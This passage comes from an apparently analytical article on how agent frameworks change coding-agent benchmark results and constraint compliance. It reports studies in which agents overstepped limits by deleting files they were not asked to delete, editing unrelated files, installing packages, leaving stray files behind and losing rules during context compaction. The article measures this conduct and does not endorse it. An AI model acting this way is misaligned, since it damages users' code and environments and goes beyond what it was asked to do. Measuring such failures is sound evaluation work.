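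The second test also suggests that bad luck contributed to OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit. OpenCode had failed all 41 of those tasks in its first run, but it passed 58.5% of the new attempts without modification. Some improvement is expected when researchers select tasks that an agent failed, and in a new run it could also fail tasks that it had passed. But the deficit comes from one run of the larger set per framework, so a second full run might well shrink it.

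### How small a difference can a benchmark detect?

When two frameworks attempt the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ help to show which is better. On the 45 hard tasks, two runs typically differ on about six. If the frameworks are equally good, each of those six is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all six favour the same framework is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

This probability is just below the usual 5% threshold, and the gap is 13 points. If one of the six disagreements had gone the other way, the gap would be 9 points and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 22%. Liu and Han calculate that the test would detect a true difference of about 13 points only half the time. At this rate of disagreement, it would detect even the largest possible difference less than 80% of the time.

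For larger benchmarks, the smallest difference that a single pair of runs will detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × √(d / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two runs differ and n is the number of tasks. With d = 14% and n = 445, this gives 5.0 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,700 tasks, though additional runs of each task would also help.

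Vats and Golev compared three frameworks on two models with 50 tasks and one run each. The differences in pass rate ranged from 0 to 8 points. Even the largest had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, so the results are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

### Tuning for a particular partner

A company that develops both a model and a framework can tune each for the other, which gives its framework an advantage when that model is the shared one. Liu and Han cite a loss of up to 29 points when tuned models move to a different framework. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) reported that figure in *DCAS*. They tested four open models that other developers had fine-tuned for coding, along with the original models. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two of the four.

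| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, tuned from it in OpenHands | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, tuned from it in OpenHands | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The 29-point loss is the Nebius model's fall from 49.7% to 20.4%. In the same table, SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls.

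The tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, so other differences in set-up may explain part of the losses. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gaps to fine-tuning because the original models lost fewer points. This is less clear in relative terms, since the original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the tuned Nebius model lost 59%. All these models are fairly small, and stronger ones may adapt better to an unfamiliar framework.

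Evidence from commercial models is mixed. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, using each developer's own framework and a neutral one, deepagents. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's framework than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The 95% intervals include an advantage of about seven points for either developer's framework. In its developer's framework, Opus scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on programming-contest problems, though Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results.

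A model doesn't always score higher in its developer's own framework. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of Harbor-Index's 82 difficult tasks in Codex, OpenAI's framework, and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a gap of seven tasks in a single run. But on the Vals AI leaderboard, the same model scored six points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent.

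### Compatibility layers and adapters

Frameworks and models don't always use the same interface. Claude Code uses Anthropic's interface, so Liu and Han had to use a compatibility layer to translate its requests for other companies' models. A faulty translation could make the framework look worse than it is. Two of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tuned failed completely in Claude Code at first, because its fixed context limit conflicted with the length the models had been trained on.

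To test whether the layer was lowering Claude Code's results, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface in all three frameworks. On 391 tasks, the model passed 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, and Claude Code had no lead on the hard tasks. So Claude Code didn't have a large lead without the layer, but there was little room for one because the model passed 358 of the tasks in all three frameworks. A layer could also still cause problems for a different model.

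A general-purpose framework also needs an adapter to connect it to a coding benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the framework OpenClaw on the model GLM 5.1 with two adapters. In the current version of the paper, which averages three runs, the pass rate was 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. The first version reported 19.1% and 73.4%.

The same framework on the same model scored about 52 points higher with the full adapter than with the minimal one. The minimal adapter makes the model write out its patch as text, and a wrong line number can make the patch unusable. The full adapter lets the agent edit the files and then extracts the changes automatically. It also prepares the workspace more thoroughly, so the patch format may not explain the whole gap. A researcher who wrote a full adapter for one framework and a minimal one for another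 would mostly be comparing adapters.

### Time limits and token budgets

Unequal time limits are a problem, though they don't always change the result. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, Liu and Han initially gave OpenCode 96 minutes per attempt and Claude Code ten hours. When they gave OpenCode ten hours as well, its timeouts fell from 12 to zero over two runs, but its passes rose only from 31 to 32.

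The comparison also depends on how timeouts are scored. In Arjmandi's tests, 22 of the 81 runs that reached the 20-minute limit had already produced a passing patch. Those runs count as passes if the comparison measures whether the agent wrote correct code, but as failures if it measures whether the agent finished the job on its own.

A turn limit can favour one framework even if it's the same for all. Vats and Golev allowed Goose and OpenHands 40 turns, but couldn't set a limit for OpenCode. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's attempts, depending on the model, reached 40 turns or more. The same limit would have cut those attempts short, but the frameworks also define a turn differently.

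Some frameworks use far more tokens than others. In Vats and Golev's tests, OpenCode used about 40 times as many per solved task as Goose. Giving every framework the same token budget would therefore change what the comparison measures. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three frameworks passed about 83% of the larger set without a budget. If attempts that used more than about 7,900 output tokens counted as failures, Claude Code would pass 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

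These budgeted scores are hypothetical, because Liu and Han applied the limit after the runs finished. An agent that knew its budget might have worked differently. Scoring under a budget makes sense if the user has one, but otherwise it penalises a framework for spending tokens that the user would willingly pay for.

### Products sold only as a pair

Thangarajah and colleagues describe Claude Code as tightly coupled to Anthropic's models, and they built software to intercept its requests and send them to other models. If a company sells its framework only with its own model, a shared-model comparison tests a combination that customers can't buy. The result may interest researchers, but customers need to compare the products as sold.

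Such a comparison can't show how much of the winner's lead comes from its framework. Suppose X is available only with model 1 and Y only with model 2. In the earlier example, the X product beats the Y product by 72% to 50%. If we replace X with Y first, the score falls from 72% to 60%, which suggests that X adds 12 points relative to Y. If we replace the model first, the score falls to 42%, and then replacing X with Y raises it to 50%, which suggests that X subtracts 8 points. Because the framework and model interact, there's no single correct way to divide the 22-point lead between them.

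### Why do some studies find much larger effects?

Zheng and colleagues compared seven frameworks on three models, running each framework-model pair three times on 350 tasks. On Qwen 3.6-flash, the best and worst frameworks were 24.3 points apart. (The first version of the paper reported 27.4 points, from single runs of five frameworks.) Hermes Agent had the highest average on all three models, whereas Liu and Han found no consistent leader.

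Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the framework often matters more than the choice between similarly capable leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard framework and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard framework were only 4.9 points apart. The researchers want benchmarks to disclose the framework behind every score and either hold it fixed or vary it systematically.

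Much of their evidence comes from leaderboards and company reports, where other conditions may also have differed. They claim that the framework and the interaction together outweigh the model, but the test they propose doesn't quite match that claim. It compares the average variation between frameworks with the average variation between models, and the interaction is part of both. Wang and colleagues prove that only the main effects then determine which average is larger. If the model accounted for 40% of the variation, the framework for 30% and the interaction for 20%, the claim would be true but would fail the test.

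Two other studies conclude that the model matters more than the framework. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own framework. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst frameworks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same framework, and the gaps between frameworks shrank as models improved. The agents were public leaderboard submissions, so their developers had chosen the combinations, and they cover few of the possible pairings of 8 frameworks and 14 models.

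Part of the disagreement comes from which models each study includes. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which guarantees large differences between models. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability. The choice of models can change the answer even within one dataset. On Wang and colleagues' tasks about long patient histories, changing the framework produced 0.64 times as much variation as changing the model with all five models, but 1.45 times as much with only three.

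Weaker models also seem to depend more on the framework. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven frameworks on a range of workflows and found that scores varied less between frameworks for models with higher average scores (rank correlation −0.76). The gap in Zheng and colleagues' results was also larger on Qwen 3.6-flash (24.3 points) than on the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10.2 points).

Many of the largest gaps involve agents failing to deliver usable work. The minimal adapter produced patches that couldn't be applied, and OpenCode couldn't read SWE-Lego's tool calls. Wang and colleagues measured this on two of their four kinds of task. With the same model, the share of tasks with a usable answer differed between frameworks by up to 54 points, but on questions that every framework had answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. These failures matter to users, though they may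 be much easier to fix than poor problem-solving.

These explanations don't account for everything. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three frameworks were within 2 points of one another on the larger set, while Zheng and colleagues' seven ranged from 71.5% to 81.7%. Both studies reran the same model, but they used different frameworks, and 300 of Zheng and colleagues' 350 tasks used languages other than Python. Comparing seven frameworks rather than three also gives more chances of finding a poor one. Someone would have to run both groups of frameworks on the same tasks to find out whether the frameworks, the tasks or the adapters caused the larger gap.

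### Four designs for four questions

Whether a shared model is fair depends on what the comparison is supposed to show.

| Design | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, several frameworks | Which framework works best with this model? | Whether the same framework wins on other models |
| One shared framework, several models | Which model works best in this framework? | Whether another framework would suit a losing model better |
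| Each framework with its best model | Which available product has the highest pass rate? | Whether the framework or the model deserves the credit |
| Full grid of models and frameworks | How much do the model, the framework and their interaction each matter? | Whether the results extend to models and frameworks outside the grid |

In the example with X and Y, the first design shows X ahead on model 1 and Y ahead on model 2. The second shows model 1 ahead in both frameworks. In the third, both frameworks use model 1 if they can, and X wins by 72% to 60%. Only the full grid shows that X's lead on model 1 becomes a loss to Y on model 2.

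The third design needs separate tasks for choosing the pairs and for testing them, because a pair that wins on one set of tasks may have been lucky. *Harness-Bench* chose a framework for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choices on another. This raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one framework for every model. That gain is much smaller than the gaps between the best and worst frameworks in some studies.

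Testing every framework with every model gives the most information but can be very expensive. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on 16 pairs of models and frameworks, although their 54 benchmarks account for much of that. It is cheaper to compare the frameworks on two or three models from different companies, chosen in advance, and to rerun every pair at least once. If the same framework wins on each model by more than the scores vary between reruns, the result is much less likely to depend on one model. The same experiment can also record constraint violations, which the framework may affect differently from the pass rate.

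## Does the agent framework change how often constraints are broken?

Two frameworks running the same model can have almost the same pass rate and still differ in how often the agent breaks constraints. In ANCHOR, which adds constraints to real repository tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the tests on 37.4% of tasks in OpenCode and 37.7% in Cline, a difference of one task. But it satisfied 67.9% of the checklist items in OpenCode and 62.9% in Cline, a difference of about 170 items.

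### The same model in OpenCode and Cline

Zhu and colleagues ran nine models in both frameworks.

| Model | Pass rate, OpenCode | Pass rate, Cline | Items satisfied, OpenCode | Items satisfied, Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 37.4% | 37.7% | 67.9% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 36.9% | 66.6% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 35.5% | 33.8% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5 | 33.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
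| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 32.7% | 32.1% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 30.6% | 22.3% | 58.5% | 30.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29.3% | 31.0% | 56.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2% | 23.5% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 18.7% | 22.7% | 34.3% | 48.4% |

The median gap between the frameworks is 0.6 percentage points in pass rate and 5.0 points in checklist items satisfied. Five models satisfied more items in Cline and four in OpenCode, so the framework's effect depends on the model, as it does for pass rates.

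GPT-5.4-Mini's compliance was 27.7 points lower in Cline, and its pass rate was lower too. The gap in pass rate was similar when the model received no constraints (31.2% against 23.1% in Cline), so it seems to work badly in Cline in general. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a clearer example of compliance changing separately from task success, because it satisfied 10.5 points more of the checklist in Cline but solved only one more task.

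Zhu and colleagues didn't rerun the pairs or test the differences for significance, so GLM-5.1's half-point gap means very little. Chance is much less likely to explain GPT-5.4-Mini's loss of about 950 of 3,436 items.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of a framework matters. When a language model sorted the checklist failures by apparent cause, it attributed only 6.9% to the framework, mostly for recognisable problems such as truncated context or missing tools. But a framework's prompt could also make a model less likely to notice a constraint, and the sorting would then attribute the failure to the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't treat 6.9% as an upper limit on the framework's effect.

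### Tools and write access

Frameworks offer very different tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of their source code, counts no tools in Aider and 35 in SWE-agent. A tool that replaces a whole file lets an agent reword the comments around a function while fixing it, and the rewording doesn't affect whether the tests pass. A tool that can replace only the body of one function prevents these extra edits without making the fix harder.

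SWE-Misbehavior, which Do and colleagues released in October 2026, has the most detailed evidence on this, although its models date from 2025. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three frameworks (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The benchmark contains 7,427 tasks from 115 repositories, and each agent attempted 1,000 of them:

- **Code generation (600 tasks):** write the missing body of a function.
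- **File management (200 tasks):** delete a named file, find and delete a file that doesn't belong, or move a function to a new or existing file.
- **System interaction (200 tasks):** run or test a function.

They scored every attempt on eleven measures, which they call misbehaviours.

| Measure | What counts against the agent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The code no longer parses | Program |
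| Context | Unintended changes to surrounding code or imports | Program |
| Signature | A change to the function's name or arguments | Program |
| Body change | Unintended changes to existing code or documentation inside the function | Program |
| File create | Leaving behind a file nobody requested | Program |
| File update | Modifying an unrelated file | Program |
| File delete | Deleting a file without being asked | Program |
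| File read | Missing a required file, or opening one outside the required set | Judge |
| Environment integrity | Unnecessary changes, such as installing packages | Judge |
| Resource exhaustion | Excessive use of resources, such as rerunning a test that has passed | Judge |
| Instruction following | Failing to do the task | Judge |

Three people labelled 200 runs to check the language-model judge. Its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.85 on file reading but only 0.37 on instruction following. On environment integrity and resource exhaustion, kappa was about zero even though the judge and the people agreed on more than 92% of runs. Do and colleagues correctly explain that these violations were rare, which lowers kappa. Because they were rare, the sample also provides almost no evidence that the judge recognises them.

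Some failure patterns varied by framework and held across models. In Agno, between 32% and 58.5% of code-generation attempts ended in broken syntax, compared with at most 9% in OpenHands and smolagents. Vats and Golev similarly found that each framework they tested had characteristic failures that recurred with both models they used.

OpenHands had the most environment violations in eight of the nine combinations of model and task family, and tied for the most in the ninth. With some models, it also made frequent unrelated edits, which Do and colleagues trace to its file tool. The tool combines reading and writing, and keeps write access even when the task only requires reading. With Gemini, OpenHands modified unrelated files in 30% of system-interaction tasks, compared with 11% for smolagents. With Qwen, neither framework ever did, so write access makes such edits possible but doesn't always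 lead to them.

The smolagents results partly reflect how Do and colleagues set up the framework. It blocks ordinary file operations, so they wrote their own tools for reading, updating and deleting files, and they didn't add a terminal tool. This setup may be one reason smolagents had a low rate of environment violations.

A framework can also break few constraints because its agent does very little. With GPT-5 in Agno, the judge found environment violations in only 0.5% of system-interaction tasks, and no attempt modified an unrelated file, but the agent failed to do what it was asked in 98% of those tasks.

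### What the average hides

Do and colleagues take a simple average of the eleven measures. On file management with GPT-5, OpenHands and smolagents have the same average but different scores on the individual measures.

| Measure | OpenHands | smolagents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not followed | 8.5% | 26.5% |
| Body change | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| File delete | 16.5% | 24.0% |
| Environment integrity | 10.0% | 1.0% |
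| Resource exhaustion | 7.5% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven measures | 11.91% | 11.91% |
| Average without instruction following | 12.25% | 10.45% |

OpenHands completed the requested task more often, while smolagents misbehaved less in other ways. Averaging the two kinds of result makes the frameworks look equivalent.

Most of the gap in instruction following comes from tasks where the agent must find and delete a file that doesn't belong. The judge failed smolagents on 37 of these 50 tasks and OpenHands on 11. On the other file-management tasks, the failure rates were 10.7% for smolagents and 4.0% for OpenHands.

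Judge errors may have widened the gap. A comparison of the files before and after each run shows that OpenHands deleted at least one file it shouldn't have in 33 of the 50 tasks. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 22 OpenHands runs with a wrong deletion. The minimum for smolagents is nine.

The results are even more lopsided for Claude Code, which failed the instruction in only 0.5% of cases on system-interaction tasks but created unrequested files in 79%. Its average failure rate of 18.95% is slightly worse than the 18.14% for GPT-5 in Agno, which almost never completed the task.

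The stray files in Claude Code's runs could come from the framework, the model or the combination, because Claude Code was the only framework that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and it ran none of the other models. The model clearly can matter, since in OpenHands unrequested files appeared in 21% of system-interaction tasks with GPT-5 and 78% with Qwen.

### Is every misbehaviour a broken constraint?

The prompts in SWE-Misbehavior average about 19 tokens. A typical prompt is a request to complete a named function in a named file, and includes no instruction to leave other files alone or avoid installing packages. Most of the eleven measures therefore concern unstated expectations.

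Some of these expectations are so obvious that few programmers would think to state them. Nearly all would object, for example, if an agent deleted unrelated source files while running a function. Changing a function's signature is similar. One agent, asked to fill in a function, also changed its default arguments from numbers to empty values.

Other measures are harder to defend as constraints. An agent asked to test a function may leave a test file behind, and many programmers would be glad to have it. The file-reading measure penalises an agent for opening any file outside a list it has never seen, so an agent can be marked down for being more careful. The instruction-following and syntax measures mostly test whether the agent did the job at all.

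So the rates in SWE-Misbehavior aren't comparable with violation rates from SWE-Gate or ANCHOR, where the agent received the constraints in writing. But Do and colleagues also ran a version with written rules that made many of the unstated expectations explicit.

### Written rules or narrower tools?

Their twelve rules include limiting changes to what the task requires and removing temporary files. They also built five narrow tools. Two find related files, and the other three copy, rewrite or remove a single function. Their full system, CODE-KIT, uses a language model to pick the relevant rules and tools for each task.

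The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the three task families weighted equally. "Other misbehaviour" is the average of the ten measures other than instruction following, calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Instruction failures, smolagents | Other misbehaviour, smolagents | Instruction failures, OpenHands | Other misbehaviour, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original framework | 32.1% | 10.8% | 40.1% | 16.0% |
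| Written rules only | 44.0% | 9.9% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| All five tools, no rules | 52.6% | 6.3% | 38.8% | 13.5% |
| CODE-KIT | 23.9% | 4.3% | 24.8% | 11.1% |

Written rules alone slightly reduced other misbehaviour, but the agents failed the task more often. Do and colleagues suggest this was because the rules required precise edits while the agents still had only general-purpose tools.

Offering all five tools at once caused a different problem in smolagents. In one deletion task, the agent used the function-writing tool to build a temporary script, which failed, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. CODE-KIT avoids some of this confusion by offering fewer tools, and it lowered instruction failures and other misbehaviour in both frameworks.

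This is stronger evidence than a comparison of complete frameworks, because the model and the rest of the framework stayed the same. It suggests that a framework can improve compliance without sacrificing task success. But there are several reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere:

- Do and colleagues designed the tools around failures on the same kinds of task that they used for testing.
- Nearly half of the improvement in other misbehaviour in smolagents came from the file-reading measure, and one of the new tools lists a file's local dependencies for the agent.
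- Instruction failures on code generation in smolagents rose from 10.3% to 22.7%, even though the overall rate fell.
- With Qwen3-Coder-30B in smolagents, instruction failures fell only from 42.9% to 40.3%, and flagged resource exhaustion rose from 7.0% to 18.5%.

CODE-KIT also left OpenHands' original editor and terminal in place, so the agent could bypass the narrow tools. A framework can instead refuse forbidden actions. Do and colleagues tested this with Progent, a permission system. They wrote a policy for each kind of task, such as a ban on modifying files during system interaction, and instruction failures in OpenHands fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. The policies blocked forbidden file operations but didn't prevent unwanted edits inside a permitted file.

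### Rules that the framework adds

A framework also adds its own rules for the model, some of which the user never sees. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models follow instructions from several sources at once. Its 217 tasks run in Claude Code, Kilo or Droid, and 7,098 yes-or-no checks cover the user's request, the system prompt, project files and the framework's messages.

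In 158 of the tasks, the framework inserted reminders into the conversation, for example about confidentiality or the use of tools. Ding and colleagues had to record the messages sent to the model to find out which rules it had received. Models followed these reminders relatively well but had more trouble with skill files, which describe the procedure for a particular kind of job. In that category, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 58% of tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 on 12%.

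When a compliance score combines the framework's rules with the project's instructions, an agent can get credit for obeying its framework while neglecting the project's instructions. Such scores are also hard to compare across frameworks, because each framework adds different rules.

OctoBench's results by framework are also hard to compare because the frameworks had different sets of tasks. The overall averages imply that roughly three quarters or more of the tasks ran in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every check on 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 4.4% in Kilo, and the different tasks could explain that gap.

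The framework's system prompt may matter most when it conflicts with a project's rules. Ding and colleagues built 32 additional tasks, each with one conflict between two sources of instructions. When the system prompt contradicted a project file, every model followed the system prompt more often than the file, in 61% to 94% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the user, models followed it in 36% to 60% of cases. So an agent whose system prompt calls for short replies may leave out a detailed report that the project requires. The conflicts were artificial, so these figures don't show how often agents break project rules for this reason in practice.

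A project's rules may also fail to reach the model. In the versions that Ding and colleagues tested, Claude Code automatically loaded `CLAUDE.md`, while Kilo and Droid used `AGENTS.md`. If a project has only one of these files, some agents could miss its rules.

### What survives when the history is shortened

Shortening the history when it gets too long is called compaction, and most frameworks do it by writing a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the trigger as

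ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit, and α is the fraction of the limit at which the framework steps in. With a limit of 400,000 tokens and α = 0.9, compaction starts at 360,000. A lower α means more frequent compaction, and each new summary is another chance to lose a constraint.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what is lost in compaction by varying the point at which OpenCode compacts the context from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks of long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores each stayed about the same across these settings, although GPT-5.4 went from at least 15 compactions per run to two or fewer.

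The rules fared much worse. This version of ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. The agent can reread its code from the disk, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In real user sessions, instructions about how to work or what to avoid were lost in compaction about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

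This could lower compliance without much effect on the pass rate. But an agent can forget a rule without breaking it, since it may have no reason to do what the rule forbids. The ProgramBench figures also come from only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing.

A framework can prevent this loss by keeping the user's original message outside the summary. It can also store the full history and let the agent search it, although *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to search if nothing in its context shows that anything is missing. One framework, Pi, therefore tells the agent that it is reading a summary.

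When context is very limited, how the framework handles history can also change the pass rate. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a 20,480-token context window on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The original framework solved 43 tasks, while a version that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck solved 72. Because the two changes were tested together, the gain may not be due to the shortening alone.

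Wen and colleagues also compared compliance in Claude Code and OpenCode over their multi-turn coding sessions. Six of the eight models satisfied more constraints in Claude Code, and two did slightly better in OpenCode. Claude Code's average lead was only 2.1 percentage points, and the largest difference was 6.3 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Claude Code's lead also shrank over the session, from an average of 3.6 points in the first two turns to 0.9 points in the ninth and tenth. Wen and colleagues attribute this to OpenCode's context management, but they didn't test that explanation by changing context management alone. Fewer sessions lasted that long, so the later figures are less certain.

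A test on 30 sessions compared compliance when the same constraints were placed in a repository policy file, in the system prompt or in the user's first message. Models typically complied best when the constraints were in the policy file. A programmer can put constraints there without changing frameworks, as long as the framework loads the file.
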